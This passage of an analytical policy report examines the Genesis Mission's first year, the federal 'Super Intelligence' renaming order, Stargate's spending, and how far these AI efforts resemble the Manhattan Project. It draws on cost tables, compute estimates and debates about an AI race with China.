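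He nevertheless based his urgency on what he said AI could already do. Unlike Son at the Stargate announcement, he did not appeal to AGI. At Brookhaven he said that "AI is a tool" and that the purpose was to help scientists ask better questions.

### First reactions

Few of the early critics objected to using AI in science. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Trump Announces Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the order and called AI a "game changer" for discovery. Hendrix (2025) noted in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* that parts of the order resembled a 2024 Biden administration proposal that would also have coordinated the laboratories' supercomputers and combined their datasets. That proposal never got past planning. The resemblance suggests that the plan appealed to officials of both parties for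 reasons that had little to do with a wartime race.

The most common complaint was about funding. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser, told Ars Technica that the order was "a Band-Aid on a giant gash" after the administration's cuts to research and damage to public datasets (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2025). Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, was enthusiastic about the mission at the December hearing but said that the administration had canceled billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". In Science Business' *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask*, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was encouraged by support in both parties but said that long-term growth would depend on Congress.

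Prabhakar and Ross had ties to the opposing party, but their argument doesn't depend on that. A platform that learns from federal data needs people to keep collecting the data. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, noted another condition from Gil himself. He and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in the journal *Science* that scientists must use AI to produce verifiable results, with data, methods and code open to public scrutiny. That will be difficult wherever the platform's data or models are classified.

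CSIS thought the mission's ambition was justified but doubted that the Manhattan Project was much of a guide. The wartime emergency had overcome institutional resistance, and the project's leaders could set up new organizations, while Genesis has to reform old ones in peacetime without emergency powers. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, written by the think tank IFP after DOE published its list of challenges, makes the simpler objection that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". It recommends choosing a handful of challenges whose results Congress can check, and gives DOE's nuclear power challenge as a good example because it aims to build reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

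## The Genesis Mission's first year and the change to Super Intelligence

By early December 2026, a year after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, DOE had selected 297 research projects for it and brought in other agencies, companies and Japan. The mission's scientific results were much more limited. DOE had also largely stopped writing "artificial intelligence", because on September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead.

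### The order's deadlines

Zhang reported that DOE published its list of 26 challenges on February 12, 2026. That was almost three weeks after the order's first deadline, but DOE may still have met it, because the order required the Energy Secretary to submit the list, not publish it. Several other deadlines are just as hard to check, because officials could meet them with unpublished documents.

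| Due in 2026 | What the order requires | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| January 23 | At least 20 challenges | DOE published 26 on February 12 |
| February 22 at the latest | Science adviser's review, and a longer list with other agencies | Several agencies were contributing by July; date of review unclear |
| February 22 | Inventory of computing resources | Date unclear; DOE offered researchers supercomputers in July |
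| March 24 | First data and models, and a plan to add outside datasets | Date unclear; DOE offered researchers companies' models in July |
| July 22 | Review of robotic laboratories | Date unclear; DOE announced four robotics projects in October |
| August 21 | Attempt to demonstrate a working platform | DOE promised researchers access in July; no clear record of a demonstration |
| November 24 | First annual report to the President | No clear sign of a public version |

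The August deadline matters most because it was the only one that required something to work. In February, Gil told FedScoop that DOE would unveil a minimum viable product, a basic but usable version, later in the year. According to Wilkinson, DOE had not yet decided what form the demonstration would take.

Some kind of platform probably existed by the summer. In a July 22 press release, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), the Department of Energy (DOE) promised the winning teams access to a "Genesis Mission Platform" with supercomputers, software for running AI agents, and models from industry partners. But on September 18, four weeks after the deadline, DOE's program page still described the platform as something the mission "is building". None of the page's four latest news items, which went back to July 22, included a demonstration. Perhaps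 DOE showed something at the summit it held that day.

Before the platform deadline, FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* reported that DOE planned to deliver "on an ongoing basis". This is a sensible way to build software, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether DOE met a particular deadline.

DOE eventually went further on robotics than the review the order required. In October it said it would spend $30 million over three years on four testbeds at national laboratories, where researchers will combine robots, automated equipment and AI into tools that other laboratories can reuse (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026).

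### The awards

DOE's first large awards went mostly to its own laboratories. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects in science, including $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory, according to Zhang. It then offered $293 million in a call that was also open to universities and companies, and received more than 5,000 proposals. Gil told Axios this was a department record, about two and a half times the next-largest response (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)).

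On July 22 DOE selected 278 projects, about one in 18 proposals. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. Although companies lead few projects, 157 of them are taking part, compared with 142 universities. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and cut their operating costs. IFP had earlier singled out that challenge as a good example of a goal that Congress could check.

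The July selections were not yet grants. DOE still had to negotiate terms with each team and could withdraw a selection for any reason.

On October 8 DOE added 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million and six smaller "Phase I" awards. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), put the first-year total at 297 projects, one more than the sum of the July and October selections. The Phase II awards average about $13 million each. If the whole $293 million went to the 278 July projects, they average about $1 million each, and less if the nuclear project is excluded. It is unclear whether the $159 million is part of the $293 million.

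### What the projects need from AI

One Phase II award went to a team led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that wants to sell fusion power. The team will build a digital twin of SPARC, a fusion demonstration device. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep matched to a real machine. Operators of such a device must use magnets to confine gas hotter than the center of the Sun, and bad settings can damage the equipment. A good twin lets them test settings in software first.

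Detailed physics simulations are often too slow for this. Engineers can instead train an AI model on the results of many simulations, so that it predicts in moments roughly what a new simulation would calculate. They can then correct the model with measurements from the machine. The model only has to be fast and accurate for that one machine.

The University of Washington is leading a project on enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. An enzyme is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Many enzymes also move between several shapes as they work, so a program that predicts only the most likely shape can propose an enzyme that looks right but doesn't work. The researchers want to model the full range of shapes a chain can take and use that to design working enzymes.

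This problem is harder than predicting one shape, but the AI it requires is still specialized. Somebody also has to make and test the proposed enzymes.

Two other projects would give AI more independence. A team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory plans a shared platform that would design particle accelerators and run them autonomously. Software that runs an accelerator has to detect unexpected events and respond safely, whereas a scientist can check a model's predictions before acting on them. The University of California, Irvine, leads MAESTRO, which will use several AI agents to map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. Both projects rely on agents that can plan and carry out technical work with limited supervision, though only within one field.

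Gil's description of the technology covers both kinds of project. In the interview *Darío Gil* (Nuwer, 2026), he compared AI and quantum computers to telescopes and microscopes, and also described systems that can "learn, adapt, reason and experiment". The comparison suits the SPARC twin better than MAESTRO, because a telescope doesn't plan experiments. None of the four projects obviously needs AGI.

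For some projects, the main shortage may be data. A team led by the University of California, San Diego, plans to make a database of RNA structures five times larger so that AI models have enough to learn from. A more capable model might need fewer examples, but researchers would probably still have to measure many structures.

### Results so far

In February Gil promised "quite a lot of results this year". In October he said that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible" when scientists combine AI with their expertise, data and computing. He did not name a discovery in that statement, and DOE described what the new projects will do. The mission's public achievements in its first year are mostly selections, partnerships and access to computers.

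That is weak evidence of failure, because the July teams were only starting work and had less than five months before December, and even the projects from December 2025 had only a year. The applications from 5,000 teams show that many scientists want to take part, though as many might apply to any large new source of research money when other grants are hard to get.

DOE also launched a "metascience" initiative in October to help double the productivity of American research. Metascience is the study of how science works, including which ways of funding and organizing research produce the most. The initiative might eventually provide the measure of productivity that Wright struggled to give Congress in June. But it began almost a year after DOE announced the goal, and DOE will need a reliable estimate of how productive American research was before Genesis to show an improvement.

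### How much of the money is new

Federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to Genesis in July, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) also reported that several agencies were contributing.

Stan's article links the $5 billion to the 278 projects, which would average $18 million each. But DOE had offered only $293 million when it asked for proposals, so most of the $5 billion must be for other work. Even if agencies spent the full $5 billion in one year, it would be about half a percent of the roughly $1 trillion that the country spends on research and development annually.

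Probably little of this money is new funding that Congress added for Genesis. The order came with no funding. In June 2026, Gil told Axios that for the mission to last, Congress had to appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan law codifying Genesis. Unless Congress acted in the seven weeks before the July announcement, agencies were mostly committing money they already had or expected to get.

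Some of that money may have come from other kinds of research, and some may be paying for AI research that agencies would have supported anyway and now count as part of Genesis. Counting existing research this way takes no money from other scientists, but it would mean that the mission has added less than $5 billion in new funding. It is unclear how much of the total falls into each group.

Contributions from outside the federal budget are easier to identify as additional resources. On July 22, DOE announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, and in early June it agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan. Neither figure is necessarily cash that DOE can spend. For example, companies are supplying the winning teams with AI models and software, to which they can assign almost any dollar value.

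### The complaint about other research

When Trump signed the order, CSIS predicted that some research programs would lose money or computer time to Genesis. A year later, there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to the mission. Gil pushed back on these reports in an interview with the American Institute of Physics, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), published on November 20. He also set out a vision for an "Internet of Science".

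Gil and the scientists who worry about diversion could disagree about the same budget. Suppose an office has $100 million for materials research and reserves $30 million of it for projects that use AI. An official could truthfully say that all the money still goes to materials research, but a chemist whose experiments have no use for AI would be competing for only $70 million.

DOE has continued to fund work outside Genesis. In the same week as the October awards, it announced $96 million for 67 early-career scientists, 48 of them at universities, though the 12 Phase II projects received considerably more. The early-career awards don't show whether other programs shrank. That would require comparing each program's spending before and after November 2025 and separating the effects of Genesis from the administration's wider cuts to research.

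The concern seems reasonable even if Gil is right about his own office. He wanted Congress to provide more money, and without it any growth in Genesis has to be paid for with existing funds.

### What the renaming order changes

Trump's order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and in December he called "super" a "much more accurate term".

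Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording, as do other documents agencies had already issued, unless they are amended. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies federal law covers.

For now, Super Intelligence means whatever the law already defines as AI. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments to meet objectives set by people. A spam filter and SPARC's digital twin both fit that definition, though neither is close to superintelligence.

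The order also gave Kratsios, the science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he has to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. No new definition seems to have been published by the deadline, and eight days later *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article, still explained the term with the order's own definition. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately.

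If Congress adopted a new definition, it would matter more than the new name. Wiley expects the review to cover the laws that authorize AI research at DOE and AI standards work at other agencies. If Kratsios limited Super Intelligence to the most capable systems, many of the Genesis projects might no longer qualify. Keeping the present definition would avoid that, but the law would then apply the term "Super Intelligence" to software of ordinary ability.

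### The same projects under a new name

DOE announced Genesis projects twice, in July before the order and eleven weeks later in October after it. The July headline used the phrase "AI-Driven Scientific Discovery", and Gil looked forward to showing "what is possible when AI and science advance together". By October the phrase in the headline was "Super Intelligence for Science", and Gil talked about what is possible "when SI is integrated with scientific expertise, data, and computing".

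The research had hardly changed. In July DOE highlighted nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and fusion. Three of those fields appeared again in October, in projects on rare-earth extraction, chip design for extreme conditions, and the SPARC fusion device. The October awards are larger, and Gil said the teams had already shown what they could do, so their work may be further along. But DOE did not report that the AI had reached a threshold between July and October that would explain the new name.

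The term "AI" still appears in the October announcement because DOE kept the names of the projects. The SPARC project is still building an "AI-enabled" digital twin, and Giella counted "AI" in half of the 12 Phase II project names. The applicants presumably chose those names before September 29. Several projects with "AI" in their titles will use SI, according to the descriptions beside them.

In a heading of its October fact sheet, the Department of Energy announces a golden age of "superintelligence-enabled science". The heading spells the term as one word, while the text below it uses the official two-word label. To an AI researcher, the heading would suggest that machines far beyond human ability were already helping with the work, but the projects listed under it are the same Genesis awards.

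### Uneven use across the government

Other agencies have adopted the term at different speeds. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) summarizes several early lapses. The Pentagon used the old term when it announced an AI initiative the day after the order, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word. Recent health department press releases did not reflect the change. The National Institutes of Health posted a banner warning visitors that they might see both terms, while Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance in detention centers.

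An internal State Department cable told staff to use the new wording in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but to leave legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). Giella found that the department's page on Pax Silica, an international supply chain initiative, still used "AI" four times after introducing the project as an effort on Super Intelligence.

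She reported on December 6 that officials were mostly complying, but that some of the largest agencies still used both terms. Trump has described people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy", so officials have a reason to comply whatever they think of the technology.

The order doesn't bind states or Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep the old term, so a company selling the same software to the state and federal governments may have to describe it in two ways. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it.

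## How far the AI efforts resemble the Manhattan Project

As a share of the economy, Stargate would cost about as much each year as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, but companies run and fund it. The government leads the Genesis Mission and puts public money into it, but far less than it spent on the Manhattan Project. Neither has a single goal with a test that would show when the work is finished.

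In 2009, when some policymakers wanted a similar crash program for energy, the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compared federal energy research with both programs on funding, threat, clarity of goal, and who would use the technology. Similar criteria work for comparing the AI efforts with the Manhattan Project.

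| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Stargate | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | An atomic bomb | A man on the Moon and safely back | Data centers for OpenAI, and through them AGI | 26 challenges and a shared platform |
| Finishing test | A nuclear explosion | The crew's return | Dollars or gigawatts; none for AGI | Doubled research productivity, with no agreed measure |
| Government command | Army | NASA | None; companies decide | DOE leads, companies join by agreement |
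| Public money | All of it | All of it | Almost none directly | Over $5 billion committed |
| Secrecy | Near total until Hiroshima | Mostly open | Public buildings, private models | Mostly open, some weapons work |
| Rival | Germany | Soviet Union | China and other AI companies | China, though the order does not name it |

### Goals and finishing tests

After the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), by Martin and Halina, two scholars of the history and philosophy of science, contrasts this with AGI, which researchers do not agree on how to recognize.

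Stargate has this problem if its goal is AGI. Its spending target is much easier to check, but a finished set of data centers would be more like the wartime uranium plants at Oak Ridge than like the bomb. The plants mattered because they produced enriched uranium for the bomb, but the companies never said what Stargate would have to produce.

Genesis has too many goals. IFP noted that DOE asked for proposals in 21 priority areas that only partly matched its 26 challenges. In July 2026 the administration announced a wider set of goals for the whole government. The 18 examples in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) range from curing childhood cancer to tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. A few could have clear tests of whether they have been met. One is to build the first quantum computer that works reliably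 despite errors and is useful for science, and physicists could presumably agree on whether it works.

The government tried something similar during the energy crises of the 1970s, an effort President Jimmy Carter called the "moral equivalent of war". From 1975 to 1980 it spent about $7 billion a year on energy technology, in 2008 dollars, as much as Apollo's yearly average. Yet people generally consider the results less successful. According to the Congressional Research Service, energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell. The bomb and the Moon rockets didn't need a market because the government itself used them. Genesis looks more like the energy program in both respects. A new drug or a cheaper reactor also needs buyers.

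### Command, secrecy and rivals

Many of the physicists who could help build a bomb had fled Europe for the United States in the 1930s, and the war let the government gather them in remote laboratories under military secrecy. Martin and Halina point out that AI experts work for competing companies with quite different incentives. Trump can offer those companies land and permits, but he does not direct their research.

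The government has more control over Genesis, but *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, criticizes Washington for "standing in line like a customer" for technology it does not control. That seems right about the leading AI models, which companies develop, but less so about the laboratories and supercomputers, which DOE already has. A commentary on the legal affairs site CAFE faults Genesis for resting on an executive order and whatever money agencies can find, whereas Congress passed several acts authorizing NASA's work during Apollo.

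Groves told even Congress little about the project. According to Groves and other experts cited by the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check in February 1944 while they "remained completely in the dark" about the work. AI companies, by contrast, announce their buildings at the White House, though they keep their training methods to themselves.

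All four programs have a rival. Trump talked about China when he announced Stargate, but OpenAI also competes with Google and Anthropic for chips, researchers and customers. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, so its leaders never had to consider whether public claims about their progress would help them raise money.

### What each program cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion and Apollo $19.4 billion in the dollars of their time, which the Congressional Research Service converts to $22 billion and $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the equivalents today are about $33 billion and $147 billion.

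| Program | Dollars of the time | Today's dollars | Yearly share of US output | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion | About $33 billion | 0.4% at peak, about 0.2% on average | Government |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion | About $147 billion | 0.4% at peak, under 0.2% on average | Government |
| Stargate, 2025–2029 | $500 billion planned | $500 billion | About 0.4% on average, if the partners spend it all | Companies and their lenders |
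| Genesis, from 2025 | Over $5 billion committed | Over $5 billion | Under 0.02%, even if agencies spent $5 billion in one year | Federal agencies |

Stargate's $500 billion over four years comes to $125 billion a year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, put 0.4 percent of US output at about $122 billion. Stargate's plan would therefore match the Manhattan Project's peak year four times in a row. (Berg and Ho give Apollo's peak as 0.8 percent, because they count all of NASA.)

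Actual spending is almost certainly lower than planned. At an even pace, the partners would have spent about $235 billion by early December 2026. The buildings already running at Abilene cost about $31 billion, and commitments across all the sites have probably passed $100 billion. Some lag is normal because chips, the largest cost, arrive near the end of construction.

Spending $5 billion on Genesis in a single year would be about 0.016 percent of economic output, or one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Matching that peak would require $122 billion a year. Stan puts all federal research spending at roughly $200 billion.

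Much of the $5 billion was still only promised in July. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) lists more than $250 million from DOE for research awards and an estimated $100 million or more from NASA over several years. The Defense Department expected to add over $200 million that fiscal year and over $1.3 billion the next. These amounts total less than $2 billion, and the largest depended on spending bills Congress had not yet passed.

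IFP says most of DOE's early funding for Genesis came from its regular budget, and some came from the July 2025 budget law, which gave the department $265 million for AI in science and nuclear security. Trump also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing, but the House had signaled before the July awards that it would leave the money out. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the President's science adviser said, on the day he announced the $5 billion, that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

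Private contributions to Genesis are harder to value because some are not cash. Google, for example, promised $40 million in AI use and cloud credits, according to AIP. The team behind the largest project, a nuclear energy effort called Prometheus, has raised more than $230 million from industry and investors, compared with a federal award of $60 million.

### What a literal AI Manhattan Project would involve

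Berg and Ho considered what a literal Manhattan Project for AI would involve. In their description, the US government would start the project, it would pool private companies' computing power, and its yearly spending on computing would reach a share of the economy similar to the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's at its peak. Stargate's planned spending is large enough, and the government started Genesis, but nobody has pooled the companies' computing power.

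In July 2025, they estimated that a project with all three features could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as it took to train GPT-4, and 500 times as many as it took to train the largest model at the time of the estimate.

Berg and Ho assumed that the project would spend $244 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of economic output, for three years, with four-fifths going to hardware. They assumed that a dollar of hardware performs about 22 billion calculations a second and that each year's chips perform 30 percent more calculations per dollar than the last year's. The project would then run all its chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, using less precise arithmetic to double the number of calculations, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁹. As a check, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed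 that the project got most of those chips. That gave it the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations.

The chips for an AI Manhattan Project would need an estimated 7.4 GW in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Gas plants already planned for 2027 would add 8.8 GW, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority.

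Stargate's plans suggest that the power estimate was optimistic. Epoch later estimated that Stargate's seven sites could run the equivalent of 20 million H100s on a little over 9 GW. At that ratio, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need about 12 GW, more than those gas plants could supply. Berg and Ho also suggested building on the Abilene campus, which they expected to reach 3.4 GW but which has about 1.2 GW.

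They assumed ample money and political support, and were not predicting or recommending a national project. They also cautioned that a war over Taiwan might persuade Washington to start one while cutting off its supply of chips, and that engineers usually test a large run with a series of smaller ones, which takes time regardless of funding. No national project had begun by December 2026, so the end-of-2027 date is probably no longer achievable.

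Berg and Ho think that putting the country's AI computers under one organization would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five, and bring growth forward by about a year, even without extra electricity. This estimate may be more useful than their headline number. Pooling the computers would require far more government control than Energy Secretary Wright wants.

### How rivals might respond

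*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that other countries would stop a Manhattan Project for AI before it finished. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which the government sends chips to a compound in the desert, where top researchers, many of them Chinese citizens, try to build superintelligence first. Satellites could easily spot the compound. China would fear both that the Americans might lose control of the AI, endangering everyone, and that they might keep control and dictate terms to China. Chinese agencies might start by spying on the project or pressuring insiders to sabotage the training. If that failed, they could attack the cooling systems or power supply with malware and, as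 a last resort, use missiles. Putting the data center underground would make construction take three to five times as long, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and they want governments to preserve it deliberately, for instance by making clear which projects they would consider threatening.

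History gives this argument only partial support. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project during the war, and Stalin responded by building his own bomb. A provoked rival might therefore race harder rather than attack, which would still be a reason against an open bid for superintelligence.

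The argument doesn't depend much on who owns the project. China would have much the same reasons to interfere if OpenAI seemed close to superintelligence. Stargate's campuses are visible enough for Epoch to measure their cooling equipment from above. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. Most of Genesis is a much less likely target, because a better model of enzymes would not let one country dominate others.

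### Known physics and an AI recipe

Martin and Halina also object that the difficult science was already done when work on the bomb began. By 1942 physicists had been studying atoms and nuclei for about half a century. Most of what remained was engineering, such as separating uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238. Nobody has a comparable understanding of the principles of intelligence, so Martin and Halina consider a crash program for AI a much riskier investment.

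This objection was stronger in 2019 than it is now. AI developers still lack a theory of intelligence, but for years they have usually been able to improve models by training them with more computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between training compute and performance on standard tests. Martin and Halina also wrote that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's funding, but the companies' planned spending now does.

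The MAUD Committee could estimate that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, but the recipe for AGI includes no comparable estimate of how many calculations are needed. Berg and Ho's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is the most that a project could afford.

The bomb was also less settled than it can seem, because knowing the physics did not make the engineering predictable. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, a blog post, stresses the project's unexpected obstacles and the brilliant ideas needed to overcome them. The first cost estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million, and the final bill was 15 times as large.

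### Whether race language creates a race

Other critics care more about the comparison's effects than its accuracy. If American officials keep saying that they are in a race, Chinese officials may decide to speed up, and Americans will take this as proof that they were right.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race would increase the risk of catastrophe and make safety research less likely to succeed, while the winner might not gain the dominance that supporters expect. An opinion article on the progressive site Common Dreams also questions what there is to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, so the least cautious developer could determine the outcome for everyone.

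Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The scientists calculated that the danger was below that limit, so the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might be less cautious and accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI, because falling behind would seem worse.

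After the war, fear of a rival did help drive an arms race. According to *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, advocates of an all-out program to build the hydrogen bomb used inflated estimates of Soviet abilities, and secrecy probably sped up the competition.

It is much harder to show that Wright's or Trump's words have had this effect on China. The Chinese government published a national AI plan in 2017, so its ambitions are older than their speeches. A commentary in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong publication, does describe Genesis as an American effort "to solidify its dominance in AI", but also says that the Manhattan Project comparison doesn't fit. One article is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing think, and American limits on chip exports probably matter more to them than the comparison does.

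### Mobilization as a defense

Officials who defend the comparison usually mean mobilization, the rapid gathering of people and equipment for a national purpose. Trump's order likens Genesis to the Manhattan Project only in urgency and ambition, and Gil called Genesis a "historic national effort reminiscent of" the wartime project. Kratsios said in July that America's greatest scientific achievements came from "national mobilizations paired with the construction of new institutions". Genesis has no secret cities and is not trying to build a bomb, but those differences don't affect the comparison these officials are making.

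This defense is reasonable and answers several of the objections about physics and secrecy. But by this defense, the comparison should be judged on money and organization, and on those the record is mixed. Genesis is broad, with more than 15 agencies contributing and 342 institutions taking part in the projects that DOE selected in July. However, its federal funding is tiny by wartime standards, and it relies mostly on existing laboratories. The $1.2 billion DOE office would have been closer to what Kratsios described.

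Genesis is not entirely civilian. The White House's July list includes faster design, testing and certification of "conventional and nuclear weapon components", a small part of the mission but the one that most literally continues the Manhattan Project.

Martin and Halina warned that people who invoke the famous Manhattan Project borrow its authority and suggest that they will succeed too. They also doubted that the project was a simple success. It produced working bombs, but scientists failed to persuade the government not to use them against Japan, and an arms race followed, as some of those scientists had predicted. Martin and Halina saw a real similarity to AI here, because the people who build it may have just as little say over its use.

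For most purposes they preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies began building the grid piece by piece, people argued for years about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. They conceded that the grid is a less dramatic comparison than nuclear weapons. It also fits Wright's priorities, since he mainly wanted more electricity for the AI race.

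## What the urgency implied about AI's capabilities

An official who says the country must hurry on AI could believe several things about the technology. He might expect AGI within a few years, or he might expect powerful but gradual progress and worry that China will pull ahead. He might want permits, a budget or private investment, and use wartime language because it helps him get them. Or he might have no settled view and be repeating what technology companies told him.

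Outsiders can't know what Trump or Energy Secretary Chris Wright privately thought. But the public record contains many deadlines and preparations, and these should look different if someone expects AGI in two years than if they expect a long contest. The reasons for the rhetoric may also differ from person to person, for example between Masayoshi Son and Wright.

### Expecting AGI within a few years

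Officials had heard that AGI was near. Son said it was coming "very, very soon" while standing beside Trump, and two weeks earlier Sam Altman had publicly predicted that it would arrive during Trump's term. The next month, Wright appeared with OpenAI's president at Oak Ridge and said AI would change the world in "the next several years". His later warning that a Chinese lead would make the United States a secondary nation also makes most sense if AI is about to become decisive, since a technology that made offices only slightly more productive each year would be unlikely to have that effect.

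The officials themselves rarely mentioned AGI, but they may have been avoiding the subject. A politician who expected AI to do most office work by 2028 might not want to say so to voters who work in offices.

The administration's main AI policy document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In its opening, Trump says that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power" and calls unchallenged American technological dominance a national security imperative. The plan does not appear to forecast AGI or give a year by which AI is expected to match people. Its safety measures direct federal agencies to test leading models for national security risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to support research on how models work internally and how people can control them. The plan also calls for stricter screening of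 orders for synthetic DNA.

A government would want all of this whether it expected AGI or only better versions of existing models. A chatbot could help somebody make a pathogen long before it could do most intellectual work. Preparations specifically for AGI would probably include a way to support people who lost their jobs to it, and rules about who may give orders to a system that can do the work of millions. They might also include the guarded laboratories that Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted. The administration announced nothing on that scale, and Trump had revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety on the first day of his second term.

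Governments sometimes prepare in secret. Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb in a note that Vannevar Bush kept in a safe. A secret program to protect AI laboratories is possible, but a secret plan to deal with mass unemployment is much less likely because Congress would have to fund it.

The two men who talked about AGI at the Stargate announcement were an investor and the head of the company he was investing in. The White House's own AI advisers were more skeptical. In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, rejected predictions of a "rapid take-off" to AGI because the leading models were performing about equally well. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his post, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes his caveat that this could change. Another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, said that events had disproved the idea that AGI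 was imminent. Both men followed AI for a living, so their doubts are fairly strong evidence that the administration as a whole did not expect AGI within a few years.

### Gradual progress and a race with China

Most of what officials said is consistent with their expecting steady gains in AI and fearing a loss to China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes a policy focused on American supremacy in a race with China and built on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Work on these would be as useful in a ten-year contest as in a two-year one.

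In January 2026, Sacks warned that America could lose the AI race because of pessimism (Fortune, 2026). This warning also suggests a long race, since pessimism slows a country down only after it leads to laws and canceled projects, which usually takes years.

The Genesis Mission's goal of doubling research productivity within a decade is another sign of modest expectations. Growth of 7 percent a year could meet that goal by late 2035 without the millions of artificial scientists that AGI would provide, so the target would be strangely low for someone who expected AGI by 2028.

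Gradual progress makes second place less frightening. If AI improves steadily in both countries and China is six months ahead, the United States gets every new ability six months late, which is unpleasant but hardly makes it a secondary nation. Wright's claim holds only if the lead grows over time or if six months is long enough to do something irreversible, such as win a war. He didn't say which he meant.

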